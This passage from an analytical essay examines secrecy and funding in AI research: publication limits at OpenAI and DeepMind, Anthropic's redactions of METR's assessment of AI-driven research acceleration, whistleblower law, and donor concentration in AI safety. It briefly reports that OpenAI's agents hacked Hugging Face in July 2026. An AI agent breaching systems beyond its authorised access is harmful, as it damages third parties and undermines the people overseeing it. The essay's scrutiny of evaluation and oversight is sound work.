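By 2025 the reported restrictions had spread to research outside both AI safety and AI ethics. According to beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*, four people told Wired that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish work on the economic damage AI might do, and that this had contributed to at least two departures. One of those who left, Tom Cunningham, quit in September 2025 after concluding that it was hard to publish good research there and that the team was coming under pressure to advocate for the company.

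OpenAI says it hired a chief economist and widened the team's scope. According to Briefly's summary of the Wired article, Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, urged the company to act as a responsible leader and "take agency for outcomes". A company's reasonable wish to solve problems as well as describe them doesn't justify publishing less about them. The evidence for the allegation is thin because it comes mostly from anonymous sources and no unpublished study has surfaced. If the allegation is true, it matters more than most because OpenAI has usage records that would help show which jobs its products affect.

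Google DeepMind's delays are better documented and easier to defend. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the lab had imposed a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing, according to the extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). One researcher could not imagine the company now releasing "the transformer papers", Google's 2017 work that underlies nearly all current chatbots. DeepMind said the new policies preserved its teams' ability to publish and contribute to the wider field.

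A rule against handing rivals a better training method is ordinary commercial secrecy. But the newspaper's sources also said that it had become harder to publish results that made Google's Gemini models look worse than competitors' models. Such results are useful to customers and regulators whether or not they help a rival. The tighter rules may also have made DeepMind less attractive to people who want to publish, according to researchers at Zeki, a research firm cited by Fortune (2026). By Zeki's figures, a quarter of those who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went to Anthropic and 14% to OpenAI. The timing is consistent with that explanation, but rivals were also offering a great deal of money, and Anthropic and OpenAI keep secrets too.

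The most prominent departure of 2026 was Jacob Coxon's, from Anthropic in September. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, Huamani (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*, and Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with him and promised a bill to pause AI development. Within days Coxon had been invited to give evidence to the British parliament, according to Koopman (2026) in *Former Anthropic researcher behind 'AI could kill us' warning*. Earlier leavers had issued similar warnings, but this time, as Nolan (2026) points out in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, senior colleagues endorsed the warning and kept their jobs.

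That same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to "pace the frontier", and the company committed to stronger outside assessment. Anthropic also tolerated Coxon's supporters, which compares well with Google's treatment of Gebru. But Coxon and his supporters had published a judgement without internal data that would let readers test it. Someone from outside had to examine the company's records to find out whether he was right.

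### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models and is funded by donations instead of fees from AI companies, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The answer bears directly on whether AI systems will soon be designing their successors. A team equivalent to two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on computing power, headcount and test results, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

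They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI caused most of the speed-up, perhaps 80% of it.

The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores. Anthropic's scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable calculations give 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gives 1.4. A sceptic could argue from these figures alone that little has changed.

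METR saw more than these figures, but Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and to describe in general terms what was missing. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the missing material includes the analysis of bottlenecks, the obstacles that might stop the acceleration from continuing. AI safety critics would want to see that analysis more than any other missing part.

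Anthropic has a serious argument for secrecy. Details of how it trains its models could help less careful developers catch up, and some safety information could be misused to cause harm directly. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) proposes giving trusted outsiders deep access and letting them publish reasoned conclusions. AI safety critics have their own reason to accept some redactions, because if the danger comes partly from a race, publishing details that help developers go faster could increase it. Mowshowitz, who expects the worst from advanced AI, accepts redactions as a condition of getting the report at all.

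However, a company that cared only about beating its rivals would want to black out much the same pages. Nobody outside can tell from the redactions which motive produced them, or whether a given passage would have helped a competitor. An AI ethics critic who thinks talk of runaway AI is marketing might suspect that a reported doubling of speed helps a company about to sell shares. According to Mowshowitz, METR's staff had expected less acceleration than they found, which counts against the idea that they were looking for an alarming result. But readers cannot check how they got from the redacted evidence to their answer.

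Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, argued in September that readers will generally have to trust evaluators not to lie, but shouldn't have to trust their judgement. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, written in a personal capacity, Cotra (2026) says readers should be able to see the evidence and draw their own conclusions. That would also let outside scientists judge whether the evaluators were any good and make it harder for companies to hire friendly ones. The November report falls well short of this standard. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a different team might have read it differently.

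A comparison of the public and private versions of Anthropic's risk report suggests that its secrecy covered more than trade secrets. In the public version, released in August, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version, which put the central estimate of the speedup just below 2 and said it might plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators. Anthropic also thought privately that its estimate was more likely too high than too low, so the public sentence was defensible, but it left out an uncertainty that would not have helped a competitor. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low,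 but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The number of redactions is a poor measure of openness, because evaluators who see more confidential information will have more to leave out. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic had the right to redact any part of this separate October review or veto its publication, and that it removed nothing. They had worked only from the company's internal risk report.

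Anthropic has since promised narrower terms. Dmytro Sizov (2026), reporting for the Ukrainian site InternetUA, writes that the company has given up any veto and will demand redactions only in set categories, such as customer data or model architecture, and that METR may say publicly whether it finds the redactions justified. For the November assessment, Anthropic could still redact anything that was not already public. Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators placing inspectors inside large banks, although METR, unlike those inspectors, has no legal authority and is there because Anthropic agreed to it.

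Liam Byrne, who chairs a British parliamentary committee, asked Anthropic for the full report in late November. On 4 December Pip White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused. She accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. A confidential copy would address most of Anthropic's stated reason for withholding the report, since the committee would not publish it to rivals, although more people could leak it. Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to subpoena Anthropic.

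### What whistleblower law covers

Employees might disclose evidence that their company won't release, but US federal law has no whistleblower statute specifically for AI. Existing rules protect people who report certain kinds of lawbreaking, including securities violations. In July 2024, OpenAI employees used these rules to complain to the Securities and Exchange Commission about the company's secrecy agreements.

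In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act with support from both parties. MeriTalk reported that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, planned a matching House bill. The Senate bill would protect people who report violations of federal law or a company's failure to deal with a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. Protecting reports of such dangers addresses the main complaint in the "Right to Warn" letter. According to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*, employees could report to Congress, the Justice Department or their own managers, and those who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back and receive double their lost pay.

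Chuck Grassley's office says 22 whistleblower and AI groups back the bill, and argues that restrictive severance and confidentiality agreements deter people from coming forward. But in June 2026 LegisLetter still listed the bill as in the committee that had received it thirteen months earlier. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

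California has gone further with its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026. The act bars developers of frontier models from punishing, or silencing by contract, certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. A risk counts as catastrophic if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The act protects reports to the authorities and to some people inside the company, and the largest developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel. The EU's AI Act extends general EU whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of that act.

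These laws fit the safety cases better than the ethics case. A member of OpenAI's Superalignment team who saw a dangerous failure today could report it to California's attorney general. Gebru could not have used the law to defend her paper, because biased training data and high energy use would rarely meet the threshold for a catastrophe, and she wanted to publish her findings rather than report them to an official. An economist with an unwelcome forecast about jobs would have the same difficulty. Even people worried about catastrophe are only partly protected. California's rule covers employees whose work involves assessing or managing critical safety risks, which probably excludes a pretraining researcher like Coxon, and it does not protect public posts.

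### How the cases compare

| Case | What the company held back | Means | Who objected | Protection at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2020–21 | A paper critical of large language models | Internal review, then an imposed departure | Gebru, Mitchell and more than 2,000 employees | Laws on reporting illegal conduct, but no right to publish |
| OpenAI, 2024 | Criticism by former staff, and computing power for safety work | Threats to equity, and closing teams | Leike, Kokotajlo and the "Right to Warn" signatories | Rules on reporting lawbreaking to regulators |
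| OpenAI, 2025 | Allegedly, research on economic harm | Reluctance to publish | Cunningham and anonymous staff | No right to publish |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | "Strategic" papers and, allegedly, unflattering comparisons | Embargo and extra approvals | Anonymous researchers | No right to publish |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Most of METR's key evidence | Agreed redaction rights | Byrne's committee | METR's right to disclose the redactions |

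Secrecy is hardest to justify in the Google case, where the disputed paper relied on published work, and easiest in Anthropic's, where the evidence included real technical secrets. Yet the public could read and judge Gebru's paper within months, while outsiders still can't examine METR's evidence. Outsiders can usually do less about a company withholding something when its reason is more legitimate.

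The ways companies limit critical research have also become less visible. Google's clash with Gebru had a named victim and a paper that anyone could look up, but journalists can find little trace of an embargo or a smaller computing budget. Most of the people who objected in 2025 did so anonymously. METR's contractual right to reveal that Anthropic had removed evidence is therefore modest but useful, because Byrne could not have asked for the missing pages without knowing they existed.

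## How a few donors shape AI safety research

METR avoids company fees by relying on donations, but donors can shape research too, and a few of them supply most of the money in AI safety. The largest is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, which looks for the most cost-effective charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The couple still funds most of Coefficient Giving's grants, which also go to global health and farm animal welfare.

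### How grants steer a field

The simplest way for a donor to steer research is to decline to fund some of it. The forum post *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities* lists work that Open Philanthropy was not funding at the time. Some of the gaps had little to do with its opinions. Foundations can't contribute to political campaigns, and many think tanks outside the United States did not want to appear influenced by an American organisation. But the list also includes most research on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of how goal-directed systems reason, which Open Philanthropy rated below its bar for funding. Researchers in that field had to find one of the few other donors or change fields.

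A donor's concern for its reputation can have the same effect. In *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures* (TimothyTelleenLawton, 2025), Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, says he thinks Moskovitz began to worry more about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024, and that this severely constrained Open Philanthropy. Habryka is not a neutral witness, because his organisation had relied on Moskovitz's money and lost it. Moskovitz has since helped to pay for Lightcone Commons, a grant programme Habryka announced in 2026.

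Coefficient Giving increasingly picks a problem first and then looks for someone to work on it. Its *Project Tailwind* calls for founders to take on "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns". *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* advertises for a recruiter to headhunt such people and offers $5,000 to anyone who refers a successful applicant. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, the funder closed an open call for proposals to free staff for this work, though it would have preferred to do both. Headhunting can fill an urgent gap quickly, but it starts from the funder's list of problems, while an open call lets researchers propose questions the funder hasn't thought of.

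A donor influences AI safety research more through people's careers than through any single grant. Suppose a physics student takes a donor-funded fellowship in AI safety. Her mentor gives her a problem, she publishes on it, and an organisation with the same donor hires her because of that paper. Five years later, she reviews applications for the fellowship. She may be very good at her job, and nobody has told her what to think, but she understandably favours candidates who find her problem interesting.

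Grants also help determine who counts as an expert. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and OpenAI asked two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the breach. Coefficient had helped start Redwood and given it $36 million the previous November, as Smith (2026) reports in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. Redwood's chief scientist and two METR researchers spent six days at OpenAI's premises, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*.

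Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Smith that this expertise clearly would not exist without philanthropy. He argued that governments move too slowly to build it, that their AI safety institutes struggle to keep staff, and that nobody should want the companies to regulate themselves. He added that regulators could later hire the people philanthropy had trained. That is a good reason to fund these people early, but it also means that donors' views of who is promising can influence whom governments hire.

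### Coefficient's share of the money

Grant databases and funders' announcements show roughly how concentrated the funding is. The figures below cover only AI safety.

| Funder | 2025, $ million | 2026 forecast, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy, which mostly advises large donors | 60 | 350 |
| OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI | 0 | 250 |
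| Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit | 30 | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, financed by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn | 35 | 30 |
| Schmidt Sciences, financed by Eric and Wendy Schmidt | 10 | 20 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 10 | no forecast |
| Four smaller programmes | 9 | 30 |
| **Total** | **554** | **1,780** |

Coefficient's share was 72% (400/554) in 2025, and the forecasts imply 56% (1,000/1,780) for 2026. Economists often measure concentration by squaring each funder's share, adding the squares and dividing 1 by the total, so four equal funders would score 4. Treating each of the smaller programmes separately, AI safety scores about 1.8 for 2025 and a forecast 2.6 for 2026.

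Several of these numbers are guesses. Coefficient's 2025 figure covers only the public grants from two of its funds. Longview's forecast is double its giving in the first half of 2026. The OpenAI Foundation's figure is an estimate of how much of about $1 billion in planned giving will go to AI safety, and the programme responsible also covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people. Some money is counted twice because the funders also give to each other. The numbers leave out governments, the companies' own safety teams and donors who don't publish their giving.

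Coefficient's forecast may also be too high. Its staff expected to give around $1 billion of Good Ventures' money for AI in 2026, according to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. But Berger put Coefficient's total giving for the year at $2 billion, and TNW reports that about half of that will go to health charities recommended by GiveWell. Grants of that size for AI and health would leave nothing for farm animals or biosecurity. If Coefficient's AI grants come to $800 million instead, its share falls to 51%.

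These errors are fairly unlikely to change the finding that it gave most of the money in 2025. Unlisted donors would need to have given more than $246 million to bring its share below half, and all the other listed funders together gave only $154 million. The forecast for 2026 is less certain, because another $220 million would be enough.

Coefficient Giving acknowledged in October 2025 that it and Good Ventures held "a concentrated share of AI safety philanthropic funding", and asked other donors to correct its blind spots. Many of its top grantees want only a minority of their money from any one source. If a group limits Good Ventures to half of its budget, every dollar from someone else lets it accept another from Good Ventures. But when one funder supplies 72% of the listed money, the recipients can't all stay below half unless they have a lot of income from outside the list.

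Small donors mostly fund small projects. Manifund, an online platform where grant decisions are public, made 234 grants in 2025, slightly more than Coefficient's 226. Its average grant was about $26,000, enough to support one researcher for a few months, while Coefficient's was about $1.8 million. Few other funders could replace a grant as large as Coefficient's average if a team lost it.

One serious argument for having only a few large donors is what philosophers call the unilateralist's curse. Suppose a project would do harm, and each funder has a 5% chance of mistaking it for a good one and backing it. With ten funders deciding independently, the chance that at least one backs it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. But having more funders also makes it less likely that a good project is overlooked. If each funder has a 40% chance of overlooking one, five independent funders all miss it only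 1% of the time. A few large donors who share their assessments would therefore probably do better than either one or ten. The calculation assumes that they judge independently, which they won't if they all hire grantmakers from the same circle.

Coefficient's share understates its influence because it also advises dozens of other AI safety donors, some of whom have billions to give. Their grants appear under their own names even when they follow its advice.

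### Wealth from Anthropic and OpenAI

The OpenAI Foundation alone accounts for more than half of the expected fall in Coefficient's share. Without the Foundation's money, that share would be 65% in 2026. The field is becoming less dependent on one donor partly because it is taking money from a body that owns part of an AI company, and much larger sums of this kind are coming.

Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 18 November 2026, at $83 each, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. Five days later, when the shares stood at $87.64, Canelakes (2026) calculated the value of Anthropic's charitable commitments in *'Voluntary, revocable'*.

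| Source | Approximate value | What stands between it and charities |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion | No timetable for giving |
| Shares pledged by Anthropic's employees, plus the company's match | $70 billion | Most staff cannot sell or give most of their shares until spring 2027 |
| 80% of the shares of Anthropic's seven co-founders | $112 billion at the listing price | The pledges are not legally binding, and the founders may have to wait up to a year |
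| OpenAI Foundation | $167 billion at the end of 2025 | Nearly all of it is OpenAI shares and rights to more of them |

In March 2026, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* estimated the co-founders' pledge at $37.8 billion. By the time the company listed, the pledge was worth three times as much because the company had become more valuable. The founders hadn't promised a larger share of their wealth.

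Most of this money will probably go to other causes. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, found charities preparing for gifts to causes ranging from global health to animal welfare. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says the company will keep its AI safety research in-house, and suggests the fund might make large donations to nonprofits or pay people directly, for example if AI disrupts their work. Anthropic wholly owns the fund, which therefore cannot independently fund Anthropic's critics. But Anthropic has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving.

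The OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of OpenAI and appoints the company's board, as Olson (2026) explains in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*. It is the largest US charity, with about $167 billion, according to a New York Times report relayed in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). In 2025 it gave away about $41 million, or about a dollar for every $4,000 it held, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). One of its three programmes, AI Resilience, funds technical work on reducing AI's risks. If that work showed that OpenAI should stop selling a model, the foundation could act through the board, but doing so could reduce its own endowment by billions of dollars.

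TNW also points out that the budget for examining AI companies now rises and falls with their share prices. A crash would cut the budget just when struggling companies might be tempted to spend less on safety. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that the fortunes of longer-standing donors Tallinn and Moskovitz also depend heavily on AI. Chen, who founded Manifund, collected comments from people in the field, one of whom replied that money for AI safety would matter less after a crash. That is true if the crash happens because AI progress has stalled, but investors can also abandon a company whose models are still improving.

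Both men invested in Anthropic in 2021, as did Eric Schmidt and the nonprofit now called Macroscopic. Including the OpenAI Foundation, funders whose backers have held shares in Anthropic or OpenAI account for about 79% of the money forecast for 2026. Most large donors to AI safety have therefore had a financial interest in a frontier lab. But much of their money comes from older fortunes made at Facebook, Google and Skype, so the 79% doesn't measure how much the AI shares have contributed.

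Coefficient supports some for-profit AI and biosecurity companies by investing in them. In October 2026 it announced that it would give any shares it receives this way to a malaria charity, to keep its policy work credibly independent, according to the Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). The commitment does not cover Moskovitz's own investments. Longterm Wiki very roughly estimates his stake in Anthropic at between 0.8% and 2.5%, and reports that he moved $500 million of it into a nonprofit vehicle in November 2025.

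Funders also have personal ties to Anthropic, which are harder to give up than financial ones. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded both GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. He led the development of the company's revised safety policy, which recommends that AI companies have independent bodies review their safety claims. According to Transformer, he has also said that Anthropic's employees could become a major source of donations for the kinds of nonprofits that might do those reviews. The Amodeis have distanced themselves from effective altruism, but nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for one of the movement's conferences in San Francisco in February 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined. Transformer also has a stake in the subject because Coefficient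 is its main funder. When Smith brought up the impression that Coefficient was the "Anthropic Foundation", Berger said it was "definitely not".

### The funding-dependence argument

Funding dependence means relying on a funder in a way that makes it costly to publish findings against the funder's interests. In 2026, critics inside effective altruism argued that AI safety was heading for this situation without anyone having planned it:

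1. Effective altruism named AI safety as one of the most important causes, so its supporters went to work at AI companies.
2. Some of those companies became enormously valuable and made these employees rich.
3. The employees will give away much of their wealth through advisers and charities that the same movement built.
4. The recipients will include organisations that evaluate the employees' own company or recommend rules for it.
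5. An organisation that needs this money will find it hard to conclude that the company should slow down or accept outside control.

The argument doesn't require anyone to be dishonest. A research institute that depends on a drug maker's money has a problem even if the drug works and the scientists are honest, because if the drug didn't work, the institute would struggle to say so. The argument also doesn't require donors to give instructions. If Anthropic's employees each give to the groups whose work they find sensible, groups that help the company manage its risks will grow faster than groups that want to stop it.

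The early steps of the argument are well documented, but how employees will give is still a forecast. Most of them can't give away their shares yet, and many may prefer to fund malaria nets rather than AI policy. They also disagree, as Coxon's resignation and his colleagues' responses showed. The argument could still hold if their views overlap enough to shift the overall balance of donations.

The last step of the argument is the weakest. A community that funds what it believes in is not necessarily corrupt. A donor who thinks Anthropic is the most responsible frontier lab might sincerely make the same grants as one protecting the value of her shares. To tell the difference, an observer would have to see what happens to a grantee's funding after it publishes something that damages Anthropic. The Hugging Face investigation can't settle this because it examined OpenAI, and a donor with friends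 at Anthropic has little to lose when a grantee criticises a competitor.

Holly Elmore, executive director of PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, has publicly accused Coefficient of not funding her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests", Transformer reports. The refusal is consistent with her accusation, but Coefficient might also doubt that protests work, or think that a pause would hand the lead to less careful developers. A fair test would check whether Coefficient rejects pro-pause organisations more often than others with similar records and budgets.

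Tallinn doesn't fit the theory well. He led Anthropic's 2021 funding round, yet his priorities for the Survival and Flourishing Fund include speed limits on AI development, committees with a veto and off-switches. A stake in an AI company evidently doesn't stop every donor from paying for attempts to restrain it. But his fund's share of the listed money is set to fall from 6% in 2025 to less than 2% in 2026, because the other donors' giving is growing much faster.

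METR shows that an evaluator can refuse this kind of money. It told Transformer that it takes no donations from AI companies, their executives or "people we work directly with on major risk management decisions". It also said that it generally applies much tighter restrictions in practice and has turned down donations to protect its impartiality. METR's criticism of Anthropic's August risk report is consistent with this policy, although one case can't show that the policy was the reason. The stated rule allows gifts from ordinary employees, and refusing them will mean giving up more money as those employees get richer. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, does accept money from large AI labs, and the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and MIRI had no published policy in March 2026 on donations from lab employees.

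The critics made testable predictions for about 2031. They expect money from Anthropic shares to exceed 40% of all funding for AI safety nonprofits. If donors give away a tenth of the employees' $70 billion each year, and all the listed funders together keep giving $1.78 billion, only about a sixth of the donated employee money would have to go to AI safety to reach that share. But donors don't have to give that quickly, and money can stay for years in donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts with no minimum annual payout.

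They also predict that funding will grow more slowly than average for organisations that recommend binding limits on frontier AI, and that METR will grow more slowly than evaluators closer to Anthropic unless it finds government or other non-industry money. These two predictions are harder to interpret because other factors could affect growth. Groups that campaign for limits often do political work that charitable foundations can't fully support, which could slow their growth for legal reasons, and a single hire could make METR do well or badly.

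Several developments could prevent the outcome the critics fear. Britain, the United States and the European Union now fund some AI safety work, and foundations with no roots in effective altruism, such as Hewlett, MacArthur and Sloan, have begun to fund AI safety or governance. Strict rules on conflicts of interest would also help. The critics agreed they would be wrong if, after five years, more than half of the money came from outside the industry and the research it paid for had led to binding limits on Anthropic.

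### What AI ethics critics say about the donors

AI ethics critics think donors built the whole community that now speaks for AI safety, which is a broader complaint than the risk that Anthropic might escape criticism. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (First Monday, 2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues describe how this community produces both its members and its knowledge. They argue that its web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, safety research, and prize competitions reinforce each other.

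A newcomer might read on a forum that AI could soon end civilisation and ask a career adviser how to help. The adviser recommends AI safety research, which is considered important partly because of forecasts by other members of the community. The newcomer's first paper appears on the same forum, where readers already accept its premises. Community members then take jobs in companies, universities and policy organisations, and journalists quote them as independent experts.

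This account explains how a belief could spread without good evidence, but it doesn't show that the belief is false. Most young fields, including AI ethics, have their own meetings, mentors and assumptions. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known people who warn about extinction, were famous scientists long before this money arrived. In 2023, Open Philanthropy offered $225,000 in essay prizes for work that might change its views about AI risk. A funder interested only in agreement probably wouldn't do that, though Open Philanthropy's staff decided what counted as persuasive.

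The criticism matters more when deciding how much weight to give agreement among experts. If ten experts learned the subject from the same mentors and read the same forum, their similar estimates of extinction risk are weaker evidence than ten independent ones. Hubinger's and Nanda's estimates of 10% or more deserve somewhat less weight for this reason.

The best-known dispute about donor influence concerned policy rather than research. In October 2023, Brendan Bordelon reported in Politico that Open Philanthropy was funding AI policy fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit to which it had given nearly $3 million in 2022. Members of Congress have few staff with technical training, so they welcome free experts, who can brief senators, suggest hearing witnesses and help draft bills. Critics told Politico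 that the network was directing policymakers' attention towards speculative catastrophes and away from harms such as discrimination.

Open Philanthropy replied that Horizon had come up with the programme and chose the fellows without its involvement. Horizon denied pursuing a policy agenda. The concern remains even if both replies are true, because a funder doesn't need to choose the fellows itself if it trusts the organisation that does. Politico showed that the fellows had access, but not that they changed how any member of Congress voted. A better test would compare the bills and witness lists of offices that hosted fellows with those of similar offices that applied for a fellow but didn't get one.

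Two months later Politico reported a similar arrangement, in which Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia had helped pay for AI fellows in Senate offices through the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Anyone who objects to Horizon's fellows because of who pays them should object to these at least as strongly, since the companies had a direct financial interest in the laws the senators were writing.

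### The foundations that fund AI ethics

Large foundations also fund AI ethics research. Gebru started the Distributed AI Research Institute in 2021 with $3.7 million, mainly from large foundations such as Ford, MacArthur and Open Society. In October 2025, ten foundations led by MacArthur and Omidyar Network announced Humanity AI, a plan to spend $500 million over five years on making AI serve people and communities. Only part of that money will go to research, and the total comes to about $100 million a year, a quarter of what Coefficient publicly gave to AI safety in 2025.

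This money looks less dependent on AI companies. Most of these foundations draw on old fortunes from cars, insurance or computers, and they wouldn't lose much if a study found that a chatbot discriminates. But they aren't completely separate from the industry. The Mozilla Foundation, a member of Humanity AI, owns a company that earns most of its revenue from Google, which pays to be the default search engine in Mozilla's Firefox browser. The FAccT conference took sponsorship from Google until 2021, when it suspended the arrangement after Gebru's and Mitchell's departures. In *AI Ethics Are in Danger. Funding Independent Research Could Help*, Baker and Hanna, two researchers at Gebru's institute, call for organisations that are free from corporate profit motives and pay the communities they work with.

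Funders shape the research agenda through the researchers they choose. A foundation devoted to social justice will tend to choose researchers who already see AI as a question of power and inequality, just as Coefficient tends to choose people who already worry about catastrophe. A researcher who suspected that a hiring algorithm was fairer than the managers it replaced might have trouble getting a grant from either. Ten foundations allow more disagreement than one, but they lose part of that advantage when they pool their money and plan together.

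Money from AI companies also reaches the community groups that AI ethics critics want to strengthen. OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announces $50 million for 163 American nonprofits, including arts groups and local news organisations. Anthropic is spending $150 million to place 1,000 fellows, trained to use Claude, in nonprofits, as Gamboa (2026) reports in *Anthropic is worth $965 billion and just hired 1,000 coaches for nonprofits*. Bella DeVaan, who studies the donations of the very rich, told Gamboa that AI companies can't decide for themselves what form their altruism should take: "The fox can't guard the henhouse." The OpenAI Foundation attaches few conditions to its grants, and recipients may use any company's AI tools or none, but a small newspaper that received about $300,000, the average grant, might still hesitate to investigate OpenAI.

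## Whether the safety movement's ideas and money helped start the race

Some donors who feared superintelligence also put money into companies that were trying to build it. Critics make the historical charge that people worried about superintelligence funded, founded or staffed the companies now racing to build it. They also make the ideological charge that the race grew out of a cluster of beliefs descended from eugenics, the attempt to improve humanity by controlling who has children. Some AI safety critics accept the first charge but reject the second.

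### Early money for DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic

DeepMind's founders started the company in London in 2010, when few scientists took human-level AI seriously. One of them, Shane Legg, said in a 2011 interview that AI was his number one risk for the century. In *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Truthdig's transcript of a 2023 discussion with the philosopher Émile P. Torres, Gebru names Elon Musk and Peter Thiel among the billionaires who funded DeepMind. Jaan Tallinn also invested. The investors had mixed motives. Musk has said he wanted to keep an eye on the technology. Thiel had given money to Yudkowsky's research institute, now called MIRI, but he is also a professional technology investor.

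Google bought DeepMind in 2014. Musk didn't trust Google with the technology, and in 2015 he, Sam Altman and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit alternative. Altman wrote in a February 2023 post that Yudkowsky had interested many of them in artificial general intelligence (AGI), had helped DeepMind get funding and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Yudkowsky wants everyone to stop building such systems, so Altman may have been teasing him, but the post is still a founder's account of where the idea for OpenAI came from.

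In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI over three years. According to its *OpenAI — General Support* (2017), OpenAI had asked about money for safety research. Open Philanthropy instead proposed general support, which OpenAI could spend on anything, although most of OpenAI's work at the time aimed to make AI more capable. As part of the arrangement, Holden Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board to oversee safety and governance with one other director. Open Philanthropy reasoned that if transformative AI arrived within twenty years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence on events than groups that worked only on risk. It also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister.

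OpenAI was already more than a year old when Open Philanthropy made the grant, but the money was a large part of the nonprofit's income. OpenAI has put its total donations at about $130.5 million, which makes Open Philanthropy's share 23%. In the forum discussion *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat?*, a defender of the grant calls it a misunderstanding to think that OpenAI might not have existed without it. The defender says Altman was offering a friendly invitation and would have managed without the money.

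That defence makes another complaint more plausible. Hoffman (2017) argued in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* that if OpenAI didn't need the money, it must have been getting something else, most obviously endorsement. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. A young researcher who worried about AI could reasonably take the grant as a sign that OpenAI was a good place to work.

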